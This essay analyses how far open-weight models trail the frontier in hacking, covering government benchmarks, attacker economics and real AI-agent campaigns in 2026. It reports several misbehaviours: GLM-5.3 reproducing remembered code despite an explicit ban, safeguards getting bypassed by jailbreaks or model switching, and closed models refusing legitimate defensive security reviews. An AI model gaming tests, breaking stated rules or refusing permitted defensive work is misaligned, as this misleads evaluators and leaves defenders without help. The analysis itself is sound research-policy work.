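The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published its first analysis of the lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

One test consisted of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, and the hardest require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. This held at all four levels of difficulty, although the expert level had only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

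The other test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled at about the point Opus 4.5 had reached, which makes the lag nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier itself.

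UK AISI concluded that open models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those from the first nine months of 2025. It treats results from the cyber range as weaker evidence than results from the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a security skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. Training on security exercises might fix the first problem but do little for the second.

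The open models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, though extra runs may not help if it can't do one of the steps. On narrow tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

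UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't look for the harness and settings that suited them best. However, the test range overstates how well models would do in real attacks, since it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result also measures only past progress. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that UK AISI had ever measured, and in July nobody knew how soon an open model would repeat them.

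### The American tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, also tested GLM-5.2, using its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several benchmarks into one scale, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. For example, if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking scores on this scale, so CAISI also found a lag of four months.

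The individual scores show how far the frontier moved in those months. ExploitBench uses flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag exercises.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

At least in hacking, CAISI's figures don't support Axios's report, published when GLM-5.2 came out, that the model's abilities as an agent rivalled those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

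CAISI also found a reason to distrust estimates of the lag that rely only on public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On CAISI's own private programming test, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The tests measure different skills, but the much larger gap on unseen material suggests that public scores make the open model look closer to the frontier than it is.

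Later in July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. The joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. Two details in the table come from press coverage. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American models' average on ExploitBench, and The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 never took full control of a program.

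| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full control of the program, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on the 32-step range | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. But the two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help once someone had given it a way in.

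### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Zhipu's further post-training had raised its exploitation scores to more than double GLM-5.2's, and CAISI found in September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

GLM-5.3, an open model, came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits about four months after Mythos Preview was announced. When Anthropic tested whether GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article from the hosting company Donweb. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be chance. Their ExploitBench scores are also close, at 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in Zhipu's own test and 57.2% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*,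 called Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits a "step-change" and a main reason Anthropic decided not to release the model generally.

Closed models had improved again by then. The journalists Baptista and Chen give Zhipu's own comparison with Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer restricted model.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
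| ExploitGym, tasks done in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks done in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The tie on CyberGym is weak evidence of how the models compare on other hacking tasks, because a benchmark stops separating strong models once they all score near its maximum. Epoch AI makes this point about the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. The ExploitGym results are more informative. Given four extra hours, GLM-5.3 solved another 25 tasks and Mythos 5 another 66, so the closed model gained more from the extra time. Similarly, UK AISI's tests found that GLM-5.2 had a longer lag behind the frontier on the long attack than on short tasks.

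Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, using an index that Epoch AI builds from several security benchmarks. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's near-tie. The index covers more than exploitation, which could explain some of the difference. Months are also a poor measure of the gap when progress comes in jumps. A model that falls just short of Mythos Preview is dated to the closed model before the jump, even if it is much closer to Mythos Preview in skill.

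It's unclear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's estimates of it fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of UK AISI's newer range. For AI skills in general, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Open models seem to be somewhat further behind in hacking than in most other skills, by months rather than years.

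### Cheating

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models began a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

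The cheating occurred in other tests. Irregular had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on its memory of the original code, either as an early clue or to confirm a finding. No rule forbade this. Irregular then ran tests that explicitly banned reproducing remembered code, and the model repeatedly did so anyway.

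Remembering the original code helps a model find a flaw that a tester has added, but not one that was already there. Scores on these tests therefore exaggerate how well a model would find flaws in real software. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so the comparison between open and closed models may be less distorted than the scores themselves. The three completed scenarios required working through simulated networks and don't depend on remembering code.

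### Safeguards

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios.

Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the method. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits commercially if customers and governments consider a free competitor dangerous. Irregular and Epoch AI also met no refusals from GLM-5.3, so there is evidence from outside Anthropic that its safeguards are weak. The claim that Claude withstood every attempt rests only on Anthropic's own tests.

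Better refusals would help mainly where a company hosts the model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Zhipu used its two-week delay to test GLM-5.3 with selected security partners, then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), so it can no longer withdraw them.

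CAISI and UK AISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their full skill. The public can't do that, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. An attacker may therefore get more from an open model that is six months behind than from a closed one that blocks the work. Saxe similarly argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that agents criminals can run privately matter more than the strongest closed model.

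### The Firefox experiment

Benchmarks can't show whether any of this is enough to attack software that millions of people use. Epoch AI tested this on Firefox, which has about 200 million users. When its maker, Mozilla, fixes a security flaw, the fix appears in Firefox's public code before users receive the update. During this interval, which security researchers call the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix and target people who still have the old version.

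In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the six browser versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, they gave the model the information that was public at its release and up to 48 hours to find an attack. The model succeeded against all six. In each case, just visiting a web page would have let an attacker read files on the visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in computing. No provider's safeguards intervened, although the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

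The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or more than $16,600 for each of six versions. This includes building a realistic offline copy of the target and running preliminary tests. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with few resources, but such a person would not have $100,000 to spend. The $1,000 figure applies to someone who already has a working set-up.

A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The failure does show that the Firefox result doesn't extend to every widely used program. The six Firefox successes also weren't independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same second flaw, which nobody had published. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the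 researchers reported it.

Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers release security fixes sooner and keep them private until then. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

The researchers used a model that anyone can download and did no training of their own. They spent their money on the test environment, the instructions, and trial and error. Publishing a finished set-up of this kind could save an attacker more than publishing a description of how to run RL would.

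### What a recipe still adds

A published recipe can still supply skills that a released model lacks, and developers may start leaving some skills out on purpose. In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training across hundreds of fields. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights.

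A model with nearly the best general skills and a deliberate gap in hacking is an obvious candidate for further training. Someone with a recipe and a collection of security environments could try to fill the gap, and might find it easy because exploitation is largely long command-line work. The gap may also be small. Ament and colleagues took Moonshot's early figures to suggest that K3.1 Pro could be stronger than GLM-5.3 at attacks like the one on Firefox. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November when it announced the model, and Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures before then. None of the independent tests described here covers K3.1 Pro or Zhipu's newer GLM-5.4.

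Stronger open models can also be trained on harder tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss never completed a cyber range unaided in 2025, but Kimi K3 completed one in a tenth of its runs. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts has about an 81% chance to include at least one success for RL to reinforce.

The attempts are expensive, however. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs $46. At that price, a training step with 4,096 attempts, as in INTELLECT-3's training, would cost about $188,000, while INTELLECT-3's own steps cost about $600. Using smaller steps and renting processors instead of paying list prices would reduce the cost, but training on whole attacks would still be too expensive for most small groups, even with a complete recipe.

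Small groups have more to gain from making an agent cheaper to run, as the Vienna researchers did for privilege escalation. A group that wants to run many copies of an agent, or run one on its own hardware, could use a recipe to train a small model on a large model's successful attempts.

A recipe also lets a group specialise a model in private, as Outflank did against Microsoft's Defender. Someone interested in one company's unusual software can build an environment around it and train a downloaded model there. Model providers wouldn't see the training, and the resulting skill wouldn't be measured by any public benchmark.

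## Which attackers would gain from a published recipe?

A published recipe would probably be most useful to spyware companies and middle-ranking states. Novices and most criminals do better with a free model and a ready-made attack tool, while the leading states can work out a recipe for themselves. In the AI-assisted attacks investigators described in autumn 2026, the attackers apparently used models that other people had trained. However, the groups that would gain most from training their own models are also better at staying hidden, so those cases are a poor guide to what these groups do.

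### The band

Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" contains people who can apply published knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. For an attacker, training also has to be worth the trouble. Let v be how much more a trained agent is worth to the attacker than the best available alternative, such as a free model in a good harness. If training costs c₀ without the recipe and c₁ with it, the recipe changes the attacker's decision only when

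c₁ < v < c₀

In the invented example used earlier, training an agent costs $400,000 without the recipe and $250,000 with it. A ransomware gang with $5 million can afford either, but it has no reason to train an agent if that agent would bring in only $50,000 more than a free one. A spyware company that expects an extra $300,000 will train one only if it has the recipe. A state agency that values the same agent at $1 million more than a free one will train it either way, so the recipe only saves the agency $150,000.

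The attackers who gain therefore have intermediate expertise. Someone who couldn't get a training run to work even with instructions gains nothing, because their c₁ is effectively infinite. Nor does a laboratory that already knows an equally good method, because its c₀ is no higher than its c₁.

Following a recipe still takes some skill. Outflank's evasion model took a specialist three months, and seven people worked on Feyospace. A newcomer has to build a reliable checker and notice when further training starts to make the model worse. Coding agents are probably making this easier, since they are already good at engineering work like setting up a published training framework. They should also make it easier to reconstruct an unpublished method from scattered papers, so they lower both c₁ and c₀. It's unclear which falls faster.

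### Why train at all?

Saving money is a weak reason for an attacker to use a published recipe. In the Vienna experiments on gaining administrator rights, the untrained DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about $0.005 per success and the small specialist about $0.002. Training the specialist cost $121, so an attacker would need roughly 40,000 successes to recover that cost (121 ÷ 0.003).

Privacy is a better reason to avoid a company's hosted model, but an attacker can get it by running an open model on their own machine. Training adds only the ability to get a skill working on a smaller machine, as the Vienna researchers did.

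Attackers have the strongest reason to use a published recipe when no general model handles their target well. The target might be a particular security product, as in Outflank's project, or software that only a few telephone companies use. Attackers can't count on the next free model to handle such a target better.

### From novices to leading states

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and every group varies widely.

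| Group | Skills | Money for training | Best alternative to training | Main reason to train | Gain from a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Can operate a finished tool | Hundreds of dollars | Free model in a ready-made attack tool | Hardly any | None directly |
| Criminal groups | Good at break-ins and extortion, rarely at machine learning | Thousands to millions | The same tools, with bought or stolen model access | Getting past common security products | Usually small |
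| Spyware and contract hacking companies | Expert exploit developers | Up to millions | Their own staff, using open models | Well-defended phones and browsers | Potentially large |
| Middle-ranking states | Security specialists, few people who have trained large models | Millions | Buying from those companies, or running open models | Local targets, independence from suppliers | Potentially large |
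| Leading states | Experts in both fields | More than enough | Methods they develop themselves | Their most secret and difficult operations | Small, mainly saved time |

A May 2025 report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, suggests that an attacker would need substantial capability to gain from a published recipe. The NCSC judged that only highly capable states had the investment, training data and expertise to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations, and that most other groups were almost certain to use or repurpose commercial and open models. But it also judged that capable open models were likely to make it easier to build similar models and narrow tools. A $121 specialist is a narrow tool, so it is consistent with both judgements.

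The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, expressed much the same view in 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This is hardly independent confirmation, because the alliance includes Britain and its wording is very similar to the British agency's.

The NCSC expected skilled criminals to concentrate on getting around safeguards and selling AI tools as a service. It expected those services to help novices, politically motivated hackers and hackers for hire, all starting from a low base. Hackers for hire don't all belong in the same row, because a freelancer who breaks into email accounts for a fee is close to a novice, whereas a company with its own exploit developers may be well inside the band.

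Companies that sell spyware to governments have another reason to train their own agents, which is that they can spread the cost over many customers. If a trained agent is worth an extra $50,000 to each of eight customers, it could be worth up to $400,000 to the company, so the company might train one even though no single customer would. The NCSC considered it almost certain that this industry would build AI into its products.

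The main weakness of the argument that only a narrow band of attackers gains is that people who can't follow a recipe can buy a finished agent from someone who can. A trained model is also a set of files, which an employee can steal or a customer can leak. Counting the attackers who could follow a recipe therefore understates how many might end up with the agent.

Middle-ranking states have the widest choice of alternatives to training their own agent. They can buy spyware, hire contractors or run an open model on their own machines, all of which are quicker. A state might still prefer its own agent if it doesn't want a foreign supplier to know its targets, or if it wants to spy on a neighbour's unusual telephone equipment. Such a state can easily afford the computing power to train a narrowly specialised agent, but it mostly lacks the experience that a good recipe provides.

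### What attackers used in autumn 2026

Much of the recent evidence concerns ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into systems they are authorised to test. A Chinese engineer published it in August 2026. It is an agent harness that works with any language model. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that criminals and states were using it against government agencies and dozens of industries. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The developer removed the original in October, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

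The Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the FBI's November alert, which lists attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of some 67,000 people. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once.

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) provides a rare view from the attackers' side. The security company found 2,557 current or former ARTEX hosts, 1,608 of them live and open to the internet. Ten had exposed their full databases by mistake, including the operators' instructions and the names of the models. Gibson (2026) summarises these databases in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*. Chinese models dominated, most often from DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family, and three of the ten systems had American models configured. Researchers saw safeguards intervene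 only against an operator using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, who then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

In one campaign against cryptocurrency services, an operator set 292 objectives and the agents pursued them without further instructions. They exchanged 400,791 messages, nearly 1,400 per objective, and recorded 230 findings. The campaign earned nothing, and the agents sometimes took a successful reply from a server as proof that they had stolen money. In 2025 the NCSC had judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The campaign doesn't refute that forecast because, although it was automated, its agents couldn't reliably tell whether they had stolen anything.

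More capable groups have used the same tool. The security company CrowdStrike says a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX with DeepSeek to target more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the campaign included extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, but notes that no government or victim had confirmed the findings. If CrowdStrike is right, even a group that can break into foreign ministries found a free model and a free harness good enough for many of its targets, though it may keep better tools for harder ones.

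Many criminals have little reason to train agents, partly because running another campaign costs so little. Starting on 25 September, one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that the hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek and Claude Code, or roughly $50 per breach. If a recipe had doubled the success rate of around 8%, the hacker would have gained about 100 more breaches. Spending another $5,000 on another 1,200 sites could have achieved the same, as long as there were enough similar sites. For this attacker, v is therefore about $5,000 for each campaign of this size. Training could be worth far more to a spy who has to get into one particular ministry, because the spy can't make up for a low success rate by choosing different targets.

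Some attackers avoid paying for models by hijacking other people's. This makes the owner pay for the computing power and protects the attacker from account bans (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). Symantec, another security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attacker's program tried to use it to plan break-ins. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, but there were far fewer attacks, because most requests were searches for exposed models or configuration files, or attempts to use stolen access keys.

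Attackers also still use closed models. Of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's data, 67.3% had used AI to write malicious software, and 6.5% had used it to help move between computers inside a network they had broken into. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes one hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies.

Government agencies describe the same mixture of sources. In November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as explaining that attackers were combining ready-made frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their activity was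 noisy enough to detect easily.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It names ARTEX, refers to other frameworks, and dates the campaigns from at least October. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's own Gemini and of other companies' tools. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both states and criminals are increasingly adopting frameworks that coordinate several agents.

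The agencies differ somewhat on what novices gain. The NCSC noted that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, while the FBI stressed how little expertise ARTEX requires. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported that Google had also warned in September that AI was extending the reach of attackers with few resources. These views are compatible if the hacking tools are old but the agent can now use them. In that case novices have gained a great deal from AI, but the gain comes from finished models and harnesses, which they can use without a training recipe.

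### Has any attacker trained its own agent?

None of these accounts describes an attacker who used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make an agent better at hacking. The seller of WormGPT, a chatbot that appeared on criminal forums in 2023, did advertise it as an open model further trained on malware data. But an advertisement is weak evidence, and WormGPT answered questions rather than carrying out attacks.

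Attackers could be training agents without anyone else knowing. They can do all the training on private or rented machines before an attack begins. The victim then sees network traffic, which looks much the same whether it comes from an ordinary DeepSeek model or a modified one. ARTEX works with any model, so traces of it don't identify the model either. The FBI's December warning lists indicators such as network addresses, file names and patterns of login attempts, which help defenders block an attack but don't show how the agent was trained.

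Much of the evidence about models also comes from attackers who made mistakes or relied on someone else's service. Check Point found ten operators who had left their databases open. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts because Vapor Panda's control server was exposed at times. Symantec's decoy attracts attackers looking for a model to steal, who are unlikely to have trained their own. Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers for that reason.

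The sample is also only ten exposed consoles. Even if one in ten ARTEX operators used a self-trained model, ten randomly chosen consoles would include no such operator about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). These ten weren't chosen at random, and operators careful enough to train a model in secret are probably less likely to leave a database open.

Better evidence could come from a seized computer holding training data and successive versions of a model, or from a defector or a leak at a spyware company. An exposed console listing an unfamiliar model would at least be a clue. So far, the public evidence supports only the conclusion that training isn't necessary for the kind of attack that became common in autumn 2026. It doesn't show whether a few well-resourced groups train agents for other purposes.

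### Saxe's argument about private use

Saxe claimed that GLM-5.2 was a greater emergency than Anthropic's restricted Mythos because attackers could use it without being watched. An attacker who used a closed model had to keep opening false accounts and persuading the model to help, and the provider kept logs that could later reveal the attacker's methods and targets to defenders. Saxe thought these obstacles had kept many attackers from using agents. GLM-5.2 removed them because anyone with eight H200 processors could run it privately. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to such models, and wanted policy to focus on getting strong models to defenders.

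The autumn attacks support part of this. Open models were popular, and the operator who abandoned Opus 5.5 did so after its safeguards intervened. But the evidence for a move to private machines is much weaker. The hacker who breached about 100 companies paid for tokens, including some for Claude Code, so fear of a provider's logs evidently wasn't decisive. Price may explain the choice. At $3 per processor-hour, eight H200s cost $576 a day, so $5,000 would have rented them for less than nine days of a campaign that lasted several weeks.

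Running a model privately doesn't guarantee secrecy either. Check Point and CrowdStrike learned what attackers had been doing by examining the attackers' exposed systems, without help from a model provider.

Saxe also overestimated GLM-5.2, which was only as good at hacking as the older Opus 4.6 in CAISI's tests. The ARTEX operators most often chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models instead, which suggests that attackers cared more about price than about having the strongest open model. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst, similarly told Forlini that open models are harder to set up but less expensive.

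Saxe mentions one kind of training, fine-tuning GLM-5.2 to agree to any request, and expects it to be trivial. This would make the model more willing to help but no more skilled. Far more attackers could do this than could train an agent with RL, but they may not need to fine-tune at all, since the later GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. If Saxe is right that most attackers just want private access to a capable model, a recipe for adding skill is of little use to them.

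### How better free models move the band

A better free model lowers the cost of training because the trainer starts closer to the goal. It can also lower v, because the alternative to training has improved. Whether an attacker still needs a recipe depends on how much the cost and v each fall.

In the earlier example, a better base model reduced the cost of training to $120,000 without the recipe and $75,000 with it. Suppose the spyware company wants an agent for an ordinary break-in. The new free model can already do much of what the break-in requires, so the extra value of training falls from $300,000 to $50,000. That is less than the $75,000 cost of training with the recipe, so the company downloads the model and skips the training. If the company instead wants to attack an unusual device that the free model can't handle, the extra value might stay at $300,000. The company would then train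 even without the recipe, because the extra value exceeds the $120,000 cost.

Better free models can therefore push attackers above or below the band. The recipe would still be decisive for a company whose extra value fell to between $75,000 and $120,000, but that range is $45,000 wide, down from $150,000.

For ordinary hacking, some attackers already seem to have nothing to gain from a published recipe. The Flash family that ARTEX operators favoured includes a model that outperformed both the Vienna specialist and the trained Feyospace models. An operator who switched from that model to one of the trained ones would have got worse results on the task the replacement was trained for.

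This could reverse if more developers deliberately weakened their models' hacking skills, as Moonshot reportedly did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. At first, attackers could keep using GLM-5.3. But as defenders fixed the kinds of flaw it can find, it would become less useful, and a recipe for teaching hacking to a newer model would become more valuable.

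## Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

Defenders can download the same models and follow the same recipes as attackers. Openness improves security if defenders use this access to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. There is good evidence that released weights have helped some defenders, but much less evidence that published recipes have.

### The case for teaching agents to hack

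*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) makes the most developed argument for giving defenders hacking agents. Its lead author, Terry Yue Zhuo, had also led the work on CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero. The paper begins with the economics of attacks. Sophisticated exploits used to take scarce experts a long time to develop, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or aimed generic tools at thousands. Most organisations never faced a tailored attack because it wasn't worth an attacker's time. An agent can make thousands of cheap attempts and needs only a few to succeed. The hacker who spent about $5,000 on more than 1,200 websites, for example, paid roughly $4 per site.

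Zhuo and colleagues also argue that safeguards built into models won't stop these attackers. A model trained without hacking material can still work out attacks from its general knowledge of programming. Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse. Output filters can miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps, and access controls stop working once a model leaks or someone releases a similar one. They conclude that attacks by agents are inevitable and that defenders need their own hacking agents to anticipate them.

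They propose benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack, because existing ones leave out steps such as chaining exploits. They also want researchers to train security agents on simulated networks, including with reinforcement learning, instead of guiding general models through fixed procedures. The trained agents would stay inside isolated, audited networks, and each version's measured skill would determine where and how it could be used. Developers would use the agents' findings to train separate models that detect and repair flaws, and would release only these separate models.

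This is a reason to build hacking agents, but not a reason to publish them. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* comes closer to making the case for release. It argues that open models give ordinary defenders capabilities that only a few wealthy organisations would otherwise have.

Zhuo and colleagues answer the objection that attackers might avoid unreliable agents by noting that criminals have often adopted imperfect tools once automation made attacks cheaper. The attacks of autumn 2026 support this reply. They also consider it unwise to rely on AI progress stalling. Six months after they listed 28.9% as the best CyberGym score, GLM-5.3 reached 84.5%. They concede that good attack data is scarce and that keeping expert agents away from criminals would be even harder than training the agents.

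The proposal has two weaknesses. It relies on access controls to contain the hacking agents, although Zhuo and colleagues themselves argue that such controls fail when models leak. They also consider it safe to release agents that only detect and repair flaws, but an attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, so a good detector would help both sides.

### When closed models refuse to help

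In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. It reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's models turned out to have carried out the attack by accident.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the security team first tried to analyse the attack logs with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. The logs, which included stolen credentials, never left the company's systems.

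Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the education company Coursera, reports a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Ng's team asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to look for security problems in OpenWorker, the team's own open-source agent. Both refused to complete the review, although Codex first mapped out possible lines of attack. The team finished the work with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

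Hugging Face and Ng both have an interest in promoting open models, but the refusals are easy to believe because defensive work often looks just like an attack. Safeguards can also let real attacks through. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes the hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, against at least 14 companies. The models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions.

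These cases show that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse them. A closed model could meet that need if its provider had vetted the defender in advance. But vetting is hard to arrange during a break-in, and the defender would still have to send sensitive logs to another company.

### Why attackers could still come out ahead

A defender has to protect every system, while an attacker needs only one way in. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, examines how AI might change this imbalance.

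Suppose a company has 200 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If AI helps the company reduce the risk to 0.1% per system, the chance falls to about 18%. But if the company can protect only half of its systems this well, the chance is still about 67%. So AI can help a defender greatly, but only if the defender uses it on almost all of its systems.

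Withers sees three reasons why that might not happen. The most capable AI takes a lot of computing power to run, so defenders may not have enough to check everything, while attackers can choose a few targets. Agents that carry out whole attacks could also act faster than people can respond. Mistakes harm defenders more, because a faulty automatic repair can break a working system, while a failed attack often does the attacker very little harm. Withers still considers the outcome undecided and expects the advantage to differ from tool to tool.

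Saxe (2026) is more optimistic in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more processors and control the software, so they can check it before release. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds less to what they can do. The maker of a popular program can also look for flaws once for all its users, which makes the cost of running AI less of a problem, but those users are safe only after they install the fix.

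The timing of a release matters. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too, but an open release gives both sides access on the same day. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can see the damage from criminal hacking and respond, which it could not do if a superintelligent AI hid its intentions and then took over. But even if a government restricted later models, the openly released model that caused the damage would remain available.

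### The PHP emergency

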